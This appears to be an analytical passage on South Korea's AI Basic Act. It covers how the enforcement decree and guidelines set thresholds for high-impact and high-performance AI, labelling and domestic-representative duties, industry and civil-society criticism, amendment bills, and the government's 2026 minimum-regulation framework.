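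MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that MSIT has also opened a formal forum where industry, academics and civil society can discuss changes to the Act. MSIT could use the forum to consult on which duties to enforce first. If it neither extends the grace period nor ends it in stages, fines and ordinary investigations can begin on 22 January 2027 for every duty that carries them.

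## How much the detailed rules should require

The Ministry of Science and ICT described its November draft as a flexible framework "with the minimum necessary requirements". Where the Act let the ministry set a threshold or an exception, it usually chose the option that applied the rules to fewer systems or companies. The September draft decree had only 34 provisions, but the accompanying guidelines ran to 400 pages, according to CCIA, an American technology trade association.

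The ministry had made most of its choices by September. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that on 24 December, two days after comments closed, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted. The comments had covered almost all of the regulatory part. *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (MLex, 2025) lists comments on the definition of an AI business, the duties of each type of business, transparency, safety, and the confirmation and operation of high-impact AI.

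### What the decree requires

Three points did change between the drafts and the final decree.

| Subject | September draft | November draft | Final decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI | 10²⁶ operations in the decree, two further conditions in a notice | 10²⁶ operations, with room to add risk factors | 10²⁶ operations and both further conditions |
| Label on ordinary AI output | Readable by people or by machines | Machine-readable allowed, with guidance that people can read | The same, with at least one text or voice notice |
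| Domestic representative | Three size thresholds | The same, or a request for data after an AI incident | The same, or a fine for disobeying an order |

According to Bae, Kim & Lee, if a system is used in one of the Act's listed high-impact areas, the company must also judge how likely and how severe any harm would be, which rights are at stake, and how much the AI adds to the existing risk. Software that schedules job interviews would probably not count as high-impact, but software that ranks the applicants probably would.

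A company in doubt can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend that by another 30. Under the September draft, a company that disagreed could ask for a second review, which gave the ministry another 30 days. CCIA wanted a 15-day answer for systems unlikely to qualify, or immunity for companies that reasonably went ahead while they waited.

For high-performance AI, the ministry kept the computing threshold at 10²⁶ throughout. It cited a California law with the same figure; the EU's is 10²⁵. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely. CCIA had asked the ministry to put these conditions in the decree, and Shin & Kim list them there. A decree gives companies a little more security than a notice would.

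A machine-readable mark is not enough to label output that people could mistake for the real thing. Later guidance also distinguishes output that stays inside a service from output users can download or share. According to the International Trade Administration, a game or chatbot can rely on a logo or pop-up, but an exported image needs clearer labelling. The draft decree also let the minister add, by notice, to the exemptions for obvious and purely internal use.

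For companies that choose to do an impact assessment, the November draft listed seven items:

- the people affected
- the rights at stake
- the nature and extent of the effects
- how people use the system
- the measures and methods of evaluation
- how the company will prevent harm and make good any losses
- planned improvements

The ministry's own example is a hiring system that discriminates by sex and so violates the right to equality.

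A foreign company without an office in South Korea needs a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in revenue the year before (about US$662 million), 10 billion won in AI-service revenue (about US$6.6 million), or a daily average of one million Korean users over the last three months of that year. The final decree made a fourth trigger much narrower. Under the November draft, a request for data after an incident would have been enough to require a representative. Now the ministry must first have fined the company for disobeying an order, which is unlikely while the ministry is holding off on both orders and fines.

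The draft decree credited measures taken under other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act. It also let a company that deployed someone else's high-impact system rely on the developer's compliance. According to CCIA's description of the September version, this applied only if the company did not significantly change what the system does.

### Too much, or aimed at the wrong company

ITIF wants the Assembly to drop mandatory labels. It argues that watermarks are fragile and give a false sense of security, because a label does nothing about the fraud or harassment a deepfake may be used for. It favors voluntary standards for recording where content came from, and separate rules for particular harms. The argument is fair for labels on images but weaker against the advance notice, which is meant to let customers know that a machine is answering.

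ITIF would also require measurable results from high-impact AI instead of paperwork. Each ministry would set targets for its own sector, and a national standards institute would design the tests. A loan applicant could learn more about a lender's system from the test results than from a published risk plan. But people would first have to agree on what counts as a fair rate of refusals, and until they did, the lender would have no paperwork to complete and no target to meet.

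The computing threshold has critics on both sides. CCIA calls computing power an increasingly outdated measure of risk. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that performs about as well as models the duties would cover but would escape them because its training used less computation. CCIA also warns that a rule falling mainly on American companies could conflict with South Korea's trade commitments. BSA, which represents business software companies, wanted the duties to apply to underlying models, not to every system built on them. Lowering the threshold to the EU's figure would cover more models, but an efficient developer can still stay under any fixed number.

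CCIA complained mainly that the rules did not separate the duties of developers from those of deployers, which are companies that build someone else's AI into their own services. If a recruiter turns a software company's general language model into a tool for rejecting applicants, CCIA argues that the recruiter should carry the high-impact duties, because the developer neither chose nor controls that use. That seems right for this case, but CCIA also wanted deployers to take the main responsibility for transparency, risk management and impact assessment in general, with developers making only "reasonable efforts" to supply information. This would move a lot of work from large American developers to their Korean customers, who may not know how the model was trained.

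The Federation of Korean Industries (한경협), a lobby for big business, made a similar complaint a year later. It sent the ministry 19 requests for changes, which it announced on 29 October 2026, according to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). It agreed with CCIA that whoever converts a general tool to a high-impact use should manage the risk. Unlike CCIA, it wanted developers to be required to hand over their risk management, explanation and user protection measures. At present, developers only have to try to help. In exchange, companies would no longer have to publish how they meet the high-impact duties.

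The federation's first request was for the law to treat AI that a company builds for its own staff separately from commercial services, unless the AI is high-impact. This would change little for a single company, because the exemption for internal use already lifts the transparency duty. Corporate groups are a harder case because each affiliate is a separate legal person. If a holding company builds an assistant that its affiliates use, it may be "providing" AI to them. The federation asked the ministry to count this as internal use if the group meets security and management requirements. That is probably the most useful part of the request, since many large Korean companies operate as groups.

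The federation also wanted a narrower definition of generative AI. The Act's definition covers systems that produce text, sound, images "or other outputs" by imitating the structure of their input data, and the federation fears that this includes software that only calculates a score or a probability. Drug companies have a similar worry about research tools. The guidelines exclude AI used for research and development from the high-impact duties, but it is unclear whether this exclusion covers software that predicts toxicity.

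The ministry published a draft notice on the responsibilities of high-impact operators in March and one on safety for high-performance AI in July. By the end of October, nine months after the Act took effect, it had issued neither in final form, so companies still lacked the official details of the Act's two most demanding sets of duties.

### Too little for the people affected

Min argued that the September draft narrowed the law's scope. Min objected that the ministry had added no areas to the high-impact list, and also objected to the high computing threshold, the reliance on developers' compliance and the size thresholds for foreign companies.

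The first objection is the strongest, because adding an area did not require a new law. The computing threshold is indeed ten times the EU's, and the two extra conditions further reduce the number of systems covered. Min overstated the other two points. A deployer can rely on the developer only for the high-impact duties, so an online shop must still tell customers about its chatbot. According to CCIA, the deployer must also leave the system largely unchanged to rely on the developer. The requirement to appoint a representative can apply to companies other than "the largest global tech giants", because a fairly small company could earn US$6.6 million in AI revenue.

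Another gap concerns people who are subject to an AI-assisted decision but did not buy the AI. The Act distinguishes a "user", who receives an AI product or service, from an "affected person", whose life, safety or rights the product or service significantly affects. The advance notice goes to users. If an employer buys a tool for screening applicants, the employer may be the user, in which case the applicants would not receive the notice.

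Loans raise a similar problem. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a lender that builds its own AI to judge applications. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer nor a deployer under the Act. On that reading, it would not have to tell applicants that AI had judged them, and applicants who don't know this can hardly challenge the result. According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang said the ministry should rule this reading out, not that the Act exempts such lenders. The business federation's proposed relief for internal tools would not create this gap, because it excludes high-impact AI. Lending is one of the Act's own examples of high-impact use, so excusing lenders that build their own systems would defeat much of the purpose.

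In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025), a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, found nothing in the Act specifically about social security and wanted the decree to fill the gap. The high-impact list does cover public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service, which should include some welfare benefits. But 양 also wanted the groups that depend on social security to have seats on the national AI committee, which a list of regulated uses cannot provide.

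Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that the Act also does not deal adequately with compensation, or with how developers and operators should share liability when an AI agent causes harm. Jeong wanted the Assembly to assess the economic and social effects before adding any new duties.

### Where the criteria for high-impact AI belong

At the August 2025 seminar, Wonjun Jeong asked for the criteria for high-impact AI to be set in legislation, and the ministry partly did this. The draft decree required the ministry to consider the area of use and the impact, severity and frequency of the risk, which gives those factors more legal weight than they would have in a guideline. But the decree does not specify how severe a risk must be for an AI system to count as high-impact. Companies have to look for that in the guidelines, which Eichen's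 *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as likely to evolve.

The ministry has a reasonable case for guidelines. The risks that matter in a hospital may differ from those in a bank, and the ministry planned to settle each sector's criteria with the ministry responsible for that sector. Guidelines are also quicker to correct. But leaving so much to them can make it unclear what the law covers. Kang asked whether the listed area that includes lending also covers insurance pricing and automated investing, whether the one that includes hiring covers other personnel decisions, and how much an AI score must influence an employee's final decision before the system counts as high-impact.

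These questions concern the boundary of the law, and a company that guesses wrong either takes on the Act's heaviest duties unnecessarily or fails to meet them. It seems better to answer them in the decree and leave worked examples to guidelines. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, made a similar recommendation in September 2026, preferring a binding law or decree to a ministry notice.

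### The evidence from 2026

The Electronic Times reported that of the 461 online enquiries to the ministry's support desk, 212 (46%) concerned transparency and 117 (25%) concerned identifying high-impact AI. A common complaint was that an invisible watermark is hardly worth using because the company must tell people about the AI separately anyway.

These figures support those who say the rules are unclear, but they do not show that the rules are too strict, since a company may ask about a light duty just to get it right. Transparency also applies to far more businesses than the high-impact duties do, so it would probably lead the list even if its rules were clearer. People turned down for a loan have little reason to contact a desk set up for companies, so its records are almost no help in judging whether the rules protect them.

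The nine amendment bills of summer 2026 point in both directions. 안 describes eight of them:

| Sponsor or subject | Proposed change | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety | Adds |
| Kim Hyun | Businesses set limits on what AI agents may do and manage their security risks | Adds |
| Jeon Jong-deok | AI for job placement, task allocation and personnel management becomes high-impact | Adds |
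| Chae Hyun-il | Public bodies carry out security reviews and control access when they use AI | Adds, for public bodies |
| Kim Woo-young | No label for simple editing, such as colour correction | Eases |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Developers apply machine-readable labels, and deployers apply visible ones | Divides |
| Lee Hoon-ki | The Act states that companies may use non-personal data for training | Eases |
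| Children and teenagers | They join the groups that AI policy must protect | None directly on businesses |

Kim Woo-young's bill resembles BSA's request, made about the September draft, to exempt minor edits that do not change the meaning of content. Ahn's bill addresses the unclear division of labour that Wonjun Jeong, CCIA and the business federation all complained about, so it perhaps has the broadest support. Jeon's bill would legislate what the government could already do by decree.

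Members of the governing Democratic Party sponsored bills of both kinds, so the bills do not show that the Assembly as a whole thinks the rules too strict or too weak. Any one bill is also weak evidence of the Assembly's view, because members introduce so many. They introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. When 안 wrote on 7 August, none of the nine bills had got beyond committee or public notice.

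The amendments that did take effect, on 21 July 2026, promote AI. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods or services, and the government can help cover the cost of AI for people who struggle to use it. The package also provides for AI research institutes and venture funding, according to Shin & Kim. None of this changes what a business must tell an applicant or customer. The amendments are also poor evidence of how the duties are working, because the Assembly passed them before the Act took effect. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reports a further amendment in October, which requires training data built in government projects to go to a shared data hub. That amendment doesn't change the disputed duties either.

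The government stated its direction most clearly on 6 November, when the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' current duties before adding more (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The framework makes exceptions for defence and security, which the Act does not cover, and allows separate laws in areas such as AI data centres. The committee also promises fast legislation if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

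Minimum regulation therefore remained policy after the decree was drafted and became guidance for every ministry. The framework does not specify which unclear duties the government will clarify, or in whose favour. The committee will check whether ministries follow the framework, but members of the Assembly can still introduce any bill.

The broadcasting and communications regulator is already planning a separate law to protect users of AI services. A proposal presented on 30 November would restrict chatbot designs that encourage emotional dependence, require AI agents to check with users before important actions, and impose penalties linked to revenue. iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) reports that one lawyer at the event wanted companies to bear the burden of proof, because the family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would struggle to prove fault and causation. Industry representatives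 accepted the need for protection but feared duplicate rules. Under the November framework, the regulator would have to show why amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law would not be enough.
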